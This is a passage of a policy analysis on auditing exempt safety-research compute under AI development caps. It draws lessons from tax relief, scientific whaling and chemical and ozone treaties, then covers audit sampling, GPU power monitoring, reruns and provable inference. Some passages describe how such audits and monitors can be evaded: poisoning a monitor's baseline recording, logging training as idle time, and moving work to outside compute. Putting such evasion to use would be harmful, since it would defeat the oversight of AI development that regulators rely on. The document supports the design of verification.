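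(e^(ηδ) − 1) / η

where δ is the relabelled fraction and η determines how quickly the risk of detection and punishment rises. Their estimate of η is about 6.8. At that value, relabelling one more yuan costs a firm about 7.6 times as much when 40% of its reported research is false as when 10% is. Small exaggerations are therefore cheap and large ones are expensive.

According to the fitted model, relabelling made up 24.2% of reported research on average. The share ranged from 4.3% at the tenth percentile of firms to 42.3% at the ninetieth, and firms with poor research opportunities relabelled the most. The programme also increased real research, by 16.4% at the median participating firm.

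InnoCom resembles a minimum share for safety research more than an exemption, because a firm gained nothing until it reached the required amount. The results support the earlier worry that a company with too few good safety projects would fill its quota with something else. But 24.2% is not an estimate of the leakage share for compute, because it leaves out honest research that also serves a second purpose, and because a tax cut may tempt firms more or less than scarce chips would.

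The 2008 reform also tightened enforcement. Local science offices had previously approved applicants. After the reform, the national science and finance ministries and the tax bureau approved them jointly, and every applicant had to undergo a special audit. All the tax records in the study date from after this change, so about a quarter of reported research was relabelled despite the stricter checks. The study doesn't measure how much worse relabelling was before. Chen and colleagues still see an advantage in auditing only the firms that apply. In their simulations, a tax credit open to every firm means less auditing of each one, and where relabelling is easy, a threshold can produce real research at a lower cost to the government.

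### Research relief in the UK

The UK's research tax relief has no threshold, so a company gains from every extra pound of research spending it reports. Companies can claim for projects that seek an advance in science or technology, and many receive cash. The relief cost £8.0 billion in 2025–26, according to HMRC, the tax authority.

HMRC estimated that 24.4% of claims by value for 2020–21 in the scheme for small and medium-sized firms were wrong or fraudulent, compared with 3.6% in the scheme used mainly by large firms, according to East Midlands Business Link's *HMRC gets tougher on R&D claims*. The government then introduced two requirements. Since August 2023, companies have had to submit with each claim a form that describes their projects and names any tax agent they used. Companies claiming for the first time, or for the first time in three years, must also notify HMRC beforehand.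 This notification rule applies to accounting periods that began on or after April 1, 2023, according to ICAEW (2025), a professional body for accountants.

| Year | Small-firm scheme | Main scheme for large firms | Overall | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 24.4% | 3.6% | not given | earlier method |
| 2022–23 | 14.7% | 3.3% | 9.9% | random investigations |
| 2023–24 | 11.1% | 3.2% | 6.4% | random investigations and desk reviews |
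| 2024–25 | 11.0% | 3.1% | 5.3% | projection |
| 2025–26 | 11.0% | 4.4% | 5.3% | projection |

The improvement is less certain than the table suggests. HMRC changed its method: it first put the 2022–23 rate at 13.3%, according to BDO's *HMRC getting tougher on R&D claims*, then revised it to 9.9%. The plausible range for 2023–24 is 3.8% to 11.1%, which includes the previous year's figure. Much of the fall also came from spending moving away from the small-firm scheme. If each scheme had kept its 2022–23 error rate, the overall rate would still have fallen from 9.9% to about 7.9%, more than half of the drop. Tighter checks may have caused some of that shift by deterring dubious small claimants, but changes in how much each scheme paid could also have contributed.

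HMRC believes the form reduced the number of bad claims, and the timing is consistent with that. The 2023–24 estimate for small and medium-sized firms comes from a random sample of 350 claims, all filed after the form became compulsory. But there is no comparison figure that clearly excludes the form's effect. *HMRC Annual Report and Accounts 2024/2025*, by ABGI UK, a consultancy that advises on such claims, describes even the 9.9% figure as taking account of the form.

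The effect of advance notice is still unknown. The sampled claims were for accounting periods that ended in 2022–23, before the notice rule applied, so the rule can't explain the fall to 6.4%. The later figures of 5.3% are projections from the same sample. HMRC probably won't publish results from random investigations of 2025–26 claims until its report for 2028–29.

Even with the form in place, inspectors found something ineligible in 109 of the 334 investigations they had finished. HMRC's figures include honest mistakes as well as fraud, so they are a reasonable parallel to relabelling through generous classification. The National Audit Office reports that its head has qualified the audit opinion on HMRC's accounts every year since 2019–20 because of errors and fraud. The auditors have so far treated an error rate above 1% as serious, but they are considering a higher limit because getting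 below 1% might cost more than it would save.

HMRC estimates an error rate of 2.0% for Child Benefit, where eligibility depends mostly on facts such as a child's age and where the family lives. Research relief requires a judgement about whether a project seeks a scientific advance, and a safety exemption would require similar judgements. But AI developers are more like the large businesses in HMRC's figures, whose error rate was 1.3%. That estimate comes from desk reviews of 106 claims, not full investigations.

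If companies relabelled 5.3% of a 10% compute exemption as safety research, the UK rate, a 15% budget would in effect become 15.5%, which hardly matters. At the Chinese rate of 24.2%, it would become 17.4%. The UK rate may be too low for a tight cap, because a company would have more to gain from relabelling. Tax relief refunds only part of its costs, while a relabelled exemption would give it computing power for capability research that it could not legally buy at any price.

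### Scientific whaling

Under the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, member countries set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. But Article VIII lets any government give its nationals permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers it thinks fit. Whaling under these permits is exempt from the rest of the treaty, and the permit holder may sell the meat. A government that wanted whaling to continue could therefore decide for itself what counted as science.

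The ban took effect for Japan after the 1986–87 season, and Japan started a research programme in the Antarctic the next season. Over 18 years, its whalers killed more than 6,700 minke whales, with a yearly sample of 300 at first and about 400 later. In 2005 a second programme, JARPA II, raised the yearly target to about 850 minke whales and added 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Australia sued Japan in 2010.

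In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (March 2014), the International Court of Justice split the phrase "for purposes of scientific research" in Article VIII into two requirements. The programme had to involve scientific research, and the killing had to be "for purposes of" that research. The Court declined to define scientific research. Australia had proposed four criteria, including peer review and clear questions, but the Court thought these described good research rather than defined the term.

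For the second requirement, the Court asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. This is an objective test, so it did not matter if some officials also wanted to keep the whaling industry alive, but the research aims alone had to justify the number of whales killed. Japan had to explain its choices because it had issued the permits. The Court did not judge whether the aims were important or whether Japan had chosen the best method.

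JARPA II failed mainly because Japan did not adequately justify its sample sizes. The sample researchers need depends on how small a change they want to detect, how quickly and how reliably. Detecting a change half as large typically takes about four times as many animals. Japan's plan calculated samples for several items, such as pregnancy rates and blubber thickness, but rarely explained the choices behind them, which consistently led to about 850 minke whales a year. The plan also aimed to detect changes in minke whales within six years and in the other two species within twelve, although one of its main aims was to study how the three compete. Japan's reasons for the six-year period changed over time, and its own expert witness called the period "arbitrary".

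The catches made the targets harder to defend. Whalers killed 853 minke whales in the first season but averaged only about 450 a year, and killed just 103 in 2012–13. They killed 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks. Japan never revised the targets or the aims. It argued that smaller samples would still give useful results, which made the Court doubt that it had ever needed 850. By then the programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers, using data from nine of those whales. In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency had told a parliamentary committee that the programme was necessary for a stable supply of minke meat.

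The Court found by twelve votes to four that the permits did not qualify. It ordered Japan to revoke them and to issue no more for JARPA II, but it did not rule out other research programmes.

*Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* argues that reviewing a research plan was a job for the whaling commission's Scientific Committee. The committee had seen the plan before Japan issued any permits, as the rules required, but it could only comment, so advance notice did not reduce the quota. It also usually adopted no majority view when its members disagreed. 63 participants declined to take part in the review of JARPA II because the committee hadn't finished assessing the first programme.

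Yusuf also thought it inconsistent to call the activities scientific research and then deny that the permits were for purposes of research. But the distinction is useful for compute, because a genuine safety project can still use far more compute than its question requires. Suppose a team claims 10 million exempt GPU-hours to study flattery, when 10,000 experiments of 30 GPU-hours each would answer the question. The team would have to explain the other 9.7 million GPU-hours, and an auditor could ask for that explanation without knowing anyone's motives.

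Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season, but it returned a year later with a new research programme and a quota of 333 minke whales a year. An expert panel of the whaling commission had found that the proposal didn't demonstrate a need to kill them. Japan had also withdrawn its consent for the Court to decide disputes over living marine resources. In 2019 it left the convention, ended its Antarctic hunt and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The judgment led to a quota about 60% lower but did not end research whaling. It also came at the end of JARPA II's ninth season, and a delay that long would be far too long for a rule meant to control AI development from one year to the next.

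### Research with chemical weapons agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, but countries still need small amounts of the agents to test gas masks, detectors and antidotes. The strictest rules in its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* apply to "Schedule 1" chemicals, which include nerve agents such as sarin. A country may keep these only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in amounts that the purpose justifies. It may never hold more than one tonne in total or acquire more than one tonne in a year. But a country that wants a weapon could present its production as protective research.

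| Type of site | Yearly production limit | Purposes | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small-scale facility per country | within the national limit of one tonne | all four | yes |
| One further facility | 10 kg | protective | yes |
| Other approved facilities | 10 kg each | research, medical, pharmaceutical | yes |
| Laboratories | under 100 g each | research, medical, pharmaceutical | no |

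The small-scale facility also has to be physically unsuitable for mass production. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, vessels above 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and their arrangement must not allow continuous operation. Inspectors can check the volume limits by measuring the tanks, whatever the tanks are used for, so a government can't get around them by describing the work differently.

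Governments must describe a new site at least 180 days before it opens, and give the same notice of changes. Each year they report what every declared site produced, and forecast what it will produce the next year and why. At the sites outside the main facility, inspectors check that the quantities match what the declared purpose requires. The judges asked a similar question about JARPA II, but inspectors ask it routinely and with access to the site.

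The rules can also be too strict for harmless work. Transfers between countries normally require 30 days' notice, which is awkward for medical tests that use tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison. An added paragraph therefore lets countries give notice at the time of the transfer for amounts of 5 milligrams or less.

There appears to be no published estimate of how often governments misuse the research allowance. The best-known breaches since the treaty took effect, including the sarin attacks in Syria in 2017 and the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in 2018, involved agents that nobody had declared. This is consistent with the research allowance being too small and too closely watched to be useful for making weapons, but it is weak evidence, because successful relabelling of weapons work as research would not have come to light. The breaches also show that no exemption rule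 can control material that inspectors don't know about, and the same applies to hidden compute.

The lowest tier, whose limit of 100 grams is a ten-thousandth of the national limit, is a possible model for small research projects. A ten-thousandth of the large company's 4% safety allowance would be about 35,000 GPU-hours a year, slightly more than the university run described earlier. A rule with these proportions would leave most small safety experiments alone. It would have to apply to a team's total for the year, as the Convention's limit applies to a laboratory's annual total. Otherwise a company could easily split one large project into a thousand small jobs, whereas a government that wanted to avoid inspection in the same way would have to build a thousand laboratories.

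### Ozone-depleting chemicals in the laboratory

The Montreal Protocol phased out most production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as CFCs and carbon tetrachloride. Laboratories kept an exemption, partly because other laws required them to test air, water or soil. According to the US fact sheet *Extension of the Laboratory and Analytical Use Exemption*, they may need a pure sample of a banned substance to calibrate their equipment. But many of these chemicals were cheap, effective solvents and refrigerants, so ordinary businesses had a reason to keep buying them by claiming the laboratory exemption.

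The conditions make the exempt product a poor substitute for the banned one. The UN Environment Programme's *Annex II* requires a purity of 99.5% for carbon tetrachloride and the main CFCs, and 99.0% for some other substances. Suppliers may sell them only in re-closable containers or high-pressure cylinders, which the EU's *Regulation (EC) No 1005/2009* (2009) limits to three litres, or in small glass ampoules. The label must state that the contents deplete the ozone layer and are only for laboratory and analytical use. Users must recycle what is left over or, if that isn't practical, destroy it. The US version, published by FindLaw, also provides for yearly reports on each substance's purity, quantity and use, and on efforts to replace it.

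Packaging laboratory-grade CFCs in small cylinders discourages misuse and makes it easier to detect. A large air-conditioning system can hold several hundred kilograms of refrigerant, so a company would have to buy dozens of cylinders to fill one, and the product would be purer and more expensive than it needs. An official who found the cylinders in a repair workshop would know at once that something was wrong.

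The treaty's members also kept shortening the list of exempt uses. According to UNEP, in 1995 they removed refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment used in laboratories, including refrigerated centrifuges, because such uses were not exclusive to laboratories or had alternatives. The exemption depended on the activity rather than the institution, so a laboratory's refrigerator was not covered. UNEP also lists later exclusions, including tests for oil in water, tests for tar in road materials, and forensic fingerprinting. Scientists may compare the effectiveness of methyl bromide, a pesticide, with that of alternatives inside a laboratory, but not in field trials, where its use would look much like ordinary farming.

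These changes resulted from a regular review under UNEP's *Decision X/19*, adopted in 1998. An expert panel reported every year on tests that laboratories could do without the banned substances, and the members then decided which uses should lose the exemption. The exemption originally had an expiry date, which the members repeatedly postponed. They finally extended it indefinitely beyond 2021, though for a shorter list of uses, and the EPA (2021), the US environmental regulator, changed its rules to match. A list of exempt safety methods could work similarly, with methods removed once they turned out to raise capability.

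As with chemical weapons, there appears to be no estimate of how much exempt material people diverted to other uses. The most serious known violation did not involve laboratories. In 2018, scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising for several years although countries reported almost no production, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. Scientists could detect the emissions because the gas accumulates in the atmosphere, whereas relabelled compute leaves no such trace outside the company.

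### Which safeguards worked

| Case | Quantity cap | Physical marker | Advance notice | Review of scale against purpose | Known relabelling or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese tax cut | none | none | application required | special audit of applicants | 24.2% of reported research |
| UK research relief | none | none | for new and returning claimants | investigation of some claims | 6.4% by value, including honest errors |
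| Scientific whaling | set by the country itself | none | yes, to a committee without a veto | by a court, in the ninth season | the whole programme failed the test |
| Chemical weapons agents | one tonne per country | size of reaction vessels | 180 days for new sites | by inspectors | no estimate |
| Laboratory use of ozone-depleting chemicals | none in the general conditions | purity, containers and labels | none in the general conditions | regular review of exempt uses | no estimate |

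Nobody seems to have measured misuse of the chemical exemptions, as tax authorities did with theirs, so the fact that the known failures are in taxation and whaling is weak evidence that physical markers and strict caps work best. A better argument for a cap is that it limits the damage even when inspectors miss the relabelling, and this applies to a compute exemption too. Whaling shows that someone other than the beneficiary has to set the cap, because Japan set its own quota and more than doubled it between its two programmes.

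Advance notice alone has the weakest record. It had no effect on JARPA II's quota, and its effect on UK claims is still unmeasured. It is more useful when an inspector later compares the forecast with what happened. The gap between Japan's targets and its catches was important evidence in court, and chemical weapons inspectors have forecasts and results for every declared site. A company could state how much compute a safety project needs before starting it. If the project then used three times as much, or the company claimed the same amount every year whatever it was studying, an auditor would have reason to look more closely.

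Checking whether a project's scale fits its purpose has the best record of the four safeguards, but only where the reviewer could impose a decision. The Scientific Committee and the Court both considered the same Japanese whaling programme, but only the Court's ruling made Japan withdraw its permits. A reviewer also needs enough expertise to recognise an inflated request. In the whaling case, expert witnesses for both sides agreed that the plan did not explain its sample sizes clearly, but an AI company's own staff may be the only people who know how large an experiment has to be.

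### Where compute is different

Physical markers are the hardest safeguard to transfer to AI compute. A GPU-hour of safety research is identical to a GPU-hour of capability research, so nothing like purity or a three-litre cylinder can mark it as exempt. A regulator could create a marker by requiring exempt work to run on a separate cluster of limited size, much as each country has one small-scale facility for its nerve agents. The exempt hours would then be easy to count, but a finding or a trained model could still leave the cluster over an ordinary network connection.

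The most important difference between these exemptions and one for AI compute is that models can be copied. A whaler can sell the meat of a whale only once, and a laboratory that destroys its leftover CFCs has none left to misuse. A company can run a model trained with exempt compute on thousands of other chips the next day, and copying the model doesn't add to the GPU-hours of the original training run. Researchers would also still know which methods worked even if the company deleted every copy.

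Quantity is also a better guide to danger in chemistry than in AI research. A laboratory with less than 100 grams of a nerve agent can do terrible harm, but it can't supply an army. The experiments behind the transformer, which researchers ran on much slower chips, would take about 28 hours on a single H100. Any cap on exempt compute that left safety researchers free to work would be well above that, so it would offer less certainty than a limit on sarin.

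Tax authorities also have the advantage of being able to correct their mistakes afterwards. According to East Midlands Business Link, one HMRC directorate had £641 million of tax under consideration in investigations of research claims in 2023–24, twice as much as a year earlier. If HMRC finds a claim was wrong, it can demand the money back with interest and penalties. A compute regulator could likewise subtract relabelled GPU-hours from a company's next budget, but the company would keep the capability it had gained, and so would anyone who had copied the model in the meantime.

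## How exempt compute could be audited

An auditor of exempt compute would therefore have to catch relabelling within weeks rather than years. The most detailed plan for this is verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), in which a company regularly reports how it divides its compute among uses and an outside auditor checks the report. Lifland proposed it on November 10, 2026, and Larsen and Dean described a procedure a week later. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and Larsen and Dean say they aren't very confident in any single detail.

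### From the log to the public report

The company first logs every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the entry lists the owner, chip type, time, GPU-hours, code and datasets. It also identifies any AI agent that started the job and any jobs or agents that the job started. Without those links, an auditor who found ten thousand small jobs run by agents could not tell which project they belonged to.

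For inference, the entry lists the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into later training. It includes the transcript unless the company has promised the customer not to keep one. The entry for a monitoring job also links to the work it monitors.

The flattery experiment would appear in the logs as a small fine-tuning job, with its script and dataset, followed by inference on two models. A capability team testing a new dataset would leave entries of the same form.

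AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, using a definition like those discussed earlier. Even a low error rate can matter, because there is much more capability research than safety research. Suppose the classifiers mistakenly exempt 1% of capability compute at Larsen and Dean's example company, which spends 64% of its compute on capability research and 4% on exempt research. The exempt category grows to 4.64% of the company's compute, and 14% of that category is capability research, although nobody has cheated. If the company cut capability research to 15% and raised exempt research to 11%, the same error rate would make capability research only about 1% of the exempt category.

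The company also has to convert different chips into one unit, and no single ratio is correct. Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but reads its memory about 1.4 times as fast, which helps with generating text and much less with most training. Suppose half of a company's chips are H100s and half are H200s, and its capability research consists mostly of agents generating text on H200s. If the company counts every chip as one H100, it can report that this research uses 15% of its compute when 17.5% would be fairer. Larsen and Dean would make the company publish its ratios, so outsiders could at least redo the calculation.

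Idle chips include spares, machines under repair and new racks not yet in use. They make up 7% of compute in Larsen and Dean's example. At a company with a million H100-equivalents, that is about 610 million GPU-hours a year, enough for almost nine training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, so an auditor shouldn't accept the figure without evidence. Electricity meters would help, because a busy chip draws far more power than an idle one.

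Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the overall division of its compute, the methods and ratios behind it, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimate of the error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 exempt projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. According to Lifland, auditors have to check both that the compute they can see follows the claimed division and that the company isn't using any other compute.

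### Doubts about the basic version

Larsen and Dean don't think this basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to evade it. Besides misclassification, they worry most about companies doing research on outside compute, which need not involve a deliberate lie either. A manager who needs to keep the reported figure low might hire a contractor that does the research on its own chips, and think of it as ordinary outsourcing. Lifland adds that a company could use another developer's public models for its own AI research. An auditor would have to look for these arrangements in contracts and invoices, since they wouldn't appear in the company's log.

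Larsen and Dean recommend that each report explicitly deny both practices, which would give a regulator a specific statement to disprove. They accept that executives might still lie, or that staff might conspire without their knowledge. But they expect a chief executive who has to vouch for the numbers to order a lot of internal checking.

With additional auditing measures, they argue, the error could stay at about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. Nobody appears to have tested this at a real developer, and how useful the audit would be depends on what the 6% is a share of. If it is 6% of reported capability research, a company at a 15% cap might be using 15.9%. If it is 6% of all the company's compute, the true figure could be 21%, and software progress would be about 16% faster by Greenblatt's function. An error that large would also be more than half of the 11% that goes to exempt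 research in the example after reallocation, so the audit could meet its target even if most of the research reported as exempt was capability research.

### What a sample of 30 projects would catch

If an auditor draws projects at random in proportion to their compute, a project with 2% of the exempt GPU-hours has a 2% chance of selection at each draw. A company therefore can't make a relabelled project less likely to be selected by splitting it into a hundred parts, because the parts' combined chance is the same. However, the description of each part would reveal less of the whole project.

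If a share p of exempt compute is relabelled, and reviewers recognise relabelled work with probability d when they see it, the probability that they find none of it in a sample of 30 is (1 − pd)³⁰. The table gives this probability for several values.

| Relabelled share of exempt compute | Reviewers recognise all of it | Reviewers recognise half | Reviewers recognise a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | under 0.1% | 2% | 48% |
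| 10% | 4% | 21% | 74% |
| 5% | 21% | 47% | 86% |
| 2% | 55% | 74% | 94% |

The relabelling rate in the top row is roughly that of the Chinese firms that claimed a research tax cut. Reviewers would almost certainly find relabelling on that scale in a sample of 30, even if they recognised only half of it. They would often miss a share of 2%, but that matters much less because, with a 10% exemption and a 15% budget, relabelling at that rate raises the effective cap to 15.2% and speeds up software progress by less than 1%.

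The chance of detecting relabelled compute also grows with each fortnightly report. If 2% of exempt compute is relabelled and reviewers recognise half of what they see of it, they have a 16% chance of missing all of it in six consecutive reports, and a less than 0.1% chance of missing all of it in a year's 26 reports. These figures assume that each report gives reviewers a fresh chance to catch it. If half of the relabelled projects have descriptions plausible enough that no reviewer would object, neither more reports nor larger samples will expose those projects. To catch them, reviewers would need to see the code and results and talk to the researchers.

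A clean sample also doesn't rule out relabelling. If an auditor with perfect judgement finds none in 30 projects, they can be 95% confident only that the relabelled share is below about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take a clean sample of about 300 projects, or 600 if reviewers recognise only half of the relabelled projects they review. At one working day per project, reviewing 30 projects every two weeks would occupy about four people full time, and reviewing 600 would occupy about 70. Developers that spend billions of dollars a quarter on compute could easily pay for either, but it would be harder to find 70 people who understand frontier research and don't work for a frontier developer.

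Reviewers will also flag some honest projects by mistake. Suppose they flag 5% of honest projects, 5% of exempt compute is relabelled, and they recognise half of the relabelled compute. On average, a sample would then produce 0.75 correct flags and 1.4 mistaken ones, so nearly two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. A flag should therefore lead to a closer look before any penalty.

The sampling works only if the auditor draws the sample, and does so after the company has closed the log for the period. It also covers only the projects that the company listed as exempt, so it would miss capability research that the company logged as idle time or as serving customers.

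### Safeguards to add, and their costs

| Safeguard | What it adds | Cost to safety research | Cost to security or confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | stops a doubtful project before it uses any compute | delay | outsiders see research plans |
| Cap on the exempt total | limits the damage if every other check fails | may block good projects | almost none |
| Separate cluster | makes exempt hours easy to count | less flexible use of chips | a second site that holds valuable models |
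| Publication of results | removes most of the private advantage | researchers may avoid realistic code | can help attackers and foreign rivals |
| Ban on reusing exempt models and data | blocks the most direct route into products | safety improvements reach products later | auditors must trace models and data for years |
| Embedded evaluators | lets someone outside the company judge purpose | staff time | more people with access to secrets |
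| Legal liability | deters deliberate misreporting | cautious companies may claim too little | secrets may come out in court |

Approval in advance is the only one of these methods that works before the company has learned anything from the project. It could delay research considerably, because safety researchers often use the results of one experiment to choose the next. Five three-week experiments run in sequence take 15 weeks, or 20 if each has to wait a week for approval. Reviewers could reduce the delay by approving a whole research programme with an allowance of GPU-hours, and by not requiring approval for small projects.

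A separate cluster for exempt work would let auditors monitor what leaves it. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so copying it out would take more than six months if the outgoing connection carried at most one gigabyte a day. But a description of a better training method fits in a few kilobytes, so no practical limit on the connection would keep it from leaving. Some of the cluster's chips would also sit idle in weeks when safety teams had little to run, and there would be too few chips when they had a lot.

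Under a strict ban on reuse, a company could not release a model that its safety team had trained to be more honest. It could repeat the training on compute that counts toward its budget, which would be trivial for something like the flattery experiment but wasteful for a run of a million GPU-hours. Charging the original hours to the budget when the company adopts the model would have the same effect without using the chips twice. Either rule would cover models and data but not findings.

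As explained earlier, publication deals with findings better than any other safeguard, though it somewhat reduces realism and security. Lifland and colleagues would also let companies meet a minimum share of compute for safety by donating that compute to outside safety nonprofits. A company has little reason to relabel work that it neither chooses nor controls. But a nonprofit may not have access to the unreleased models that most need study.

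Only embedded evaluators could judge purpose directly, because they can read proposals, follow internal discussions and ask researchers how they plan to use a result. Lifland and colleagues describe increasing levels of access: public information, answers to high-level questions, the access an ordinary employee has, and a permanent place inside the company. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

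The closest thing to a trial of such an audit is METR's review of how fast AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR used internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks, as well as employee interviews. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work. A company on the VCAD schedule would publish five reports in 11 weeks, so auditors could not study each one in this depth.

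Anthropic's redactions from the review mentioned earlier suggest how confidentiality could limit what an audit makes public. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say where it had relied on redacted evidence, and list important evidence that it could not discuss. Publishing descriptions of 30 exempt projects would raise the same problem, since the most suspicious projects may be the ones a company can most plausibly call secret. It might work for the company to give auditors the full descriptions and publish a shorter version, along with the number of descriptions it had shortened.

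Even with full access, people may still disagree. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides remained quite uncertain. An evaluator deciding whether a project was mainly about safety should expect similar uncertainty.

To create legal liability, Larsen and Dean would first make the disclosure part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, about 13 minutes of Anthropic's estimated compute spending, so they want to move the disclosure as soon as possible to financial reports or to a regulation with serious penalties. Financial reports may soon be practical because Anthropic was preparing in November to go public, and false statements to investors can lead to lawsuits and prosecution. Liability works best against deliberate lies and does little about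 generous readings of an ambiguous rule. If the penalties are severe, careful companies may also classify real safety projects as capability research.

Lifland and colleagues suggest that, with harsh penalties, interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute. A large project relabelled as exempt has traditionally needed many researchers, any of whom could report it. As AI agents take over more of the work, fewer people will know about each project, and auditors will have to rely more on the logs.

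None of the seven safeguards is enough alone, but a cap and embedded evaluators complement each other. The cap limits how much the company can gain from deceiving the evaluators, and the evaluators make the company less likely to treat the cap as a target to fill. Approval and separate clusters are easier to justify for the largest projects, where a week's delay matters little relative to the amount of compute at stake.

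### What the hardware can show

Lifland and colleagues expect government-backed embedded auditors to be enough within one country. An agreement between countries is harder to verify, because a government can help its companies hide chips, tamper with equipment or mislead inspectors. Seven of the eight international plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare rely on on-site inspectors. Three also include rerunning declared jobs to check that they produce the declared results.

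Electrical measurements are one way to check a workload without trusting the operator. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil around a GPU's supply cable to record 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a model to the current during permitted activity (inference and idle time) and used it to flag anything that looked different. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even when the training was disguised in one of five ways. It also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with ordinary inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

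The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, monitoring a million chips would produce about 2.7 million false alarms a day, so a large data centre would need a much lower rate or a way to combine the signals. The original recording is also a weak point. Leaving out idle time makes the monitor raise alarms almost constantly, so that error is easy to notice. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and later miss it, with no sign that anything is wrong.

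Under a compute budget, this sort of measurement could establish whether chips that a company reports as idle are idle, and whether the company trains for more hours than it declares. It can't distinguish exempt training from any other kind, so the flattery experiment would set off Kimpson's alarm just as a capability experiment would.

Even perfect measurements of the chips would not always show whether a job qualifies for an exemption. Suppose two teams run the same code on the same model with the same data. One wants to know how well the model breaks into computer systems, and the other wants successful attempts for its next round of training. The chips perform identical operations in both cases, so the jobs differ only in what the teams intend and what the company does afterwards. Technical tools can check some proxies for purpose, such as the amount of compute, the code that ran, the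 model that the company used and whether a later training run used the output.

One check is to rerun a declared job and compare the results. These can differ slightly even if the job was declared honestly, because adding the same numbers in a different order on a GPU can change the answer. At a May 2026 workshop, researchers presented a prototype that handles these differences for inference, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). A successful rerun would confirm that an exempt project's logged code and data are real, and a human reviewer could then judge what they were for.

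Cryptography offers a check that doesn't require handing over the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a developer commit to a particular model and then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify pacing requirements. For example, they could support a ban on reuse by showing that customers' answers come from a model whose training history auditors have examined. But they could not show whether the people who built that model had learned something from an exempt project.

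*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the proofs have a computational overhead of 70 to 95 times. If a company proved one response in a thousand, chosen at random after it had committed to all of them, the extra compute would be about 7 to 10% of its inference. That might be acceptable for an international agreement but seems excessive for a routine domestic audit.

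### How ready the tools are

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or in the near future. The amount is much easier to verify than the allocation. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, says that tools for verifying workloads are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the data centres could be turned back on.

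Participants in the May workshop took a similar view of many of the methods, though they thought the technology was becoming feasible. Some chips already have "confidential computing" features that can attest which software they are running. But these require trust in the manufacturer and its handling of secret keys, offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and are mostly unsuitable in their current versions for the largest models. Researchers have also done more work on inference than on training. A company-wide budget would need proof of how much compute a training run used, which *AViD Workshop 2026* lists as a direction for future work.

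*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system that aims to work without chips that both sides trust. Network taps would record the traffic between machines, and computers with no outside connection would examine it later. Fast, complicated hardware would rerun the jobs, while small, simple devices that each side could secure for itself would compare the results and control what information could leave. This might let a foreign inspector confirm that a declared safety experiment ran as described, without taking away a copy of the company's code.

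Even a rule that permits only inference is hard to enforce. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets out three measures and argues that at least one would have to work before inference checks could be trusted to slow training substantially:

- proof that declared work accounts for more than 95% of the chips' computation or memory
- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, which would destroy the progress of a hidden training run
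- rerunning outputs closely enough to cut the room for hidden data in them below 0.01%

No known prototype had reached any of these thresholds when the analysis appeared.

How much safety research could continue depends largely on which kind of verification governments develop first. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes checks that chips run only permitted inference from checks that training stays within agreed limits. Checks on training are technically harder but would let some training continue. An inference-only agreement would allow the simulated break-ins and much interpretability research, but not the flattery experiment, deliberately misaligned models or the university run. An international exemption for safety training would therefore have to wait for tools that can verify training, or depend on inspectors at a few shared facilities.

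AI auditors might eventually help make judgements that sensors can't. A model could read a project's proposal, code and internal messages, report only whether the project qualified, and then have its memory of everything else erased. Lifland and colleagues think this makes AI especially suitable for audits that protect secrets. But both governments would have to trust the model, and a company could still write its documents to suit it. How to get accurate answers from such a model without weakening security was still an open research question at the workshop.

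Audits can cover only the chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them, but the large data centres in its catalogue house only 15% of the total. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with intelligence agencies could find many more. Koopmanschap and Barten still estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. A developer with access to 100,000 of them could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month without claiming an exemption for safety research.
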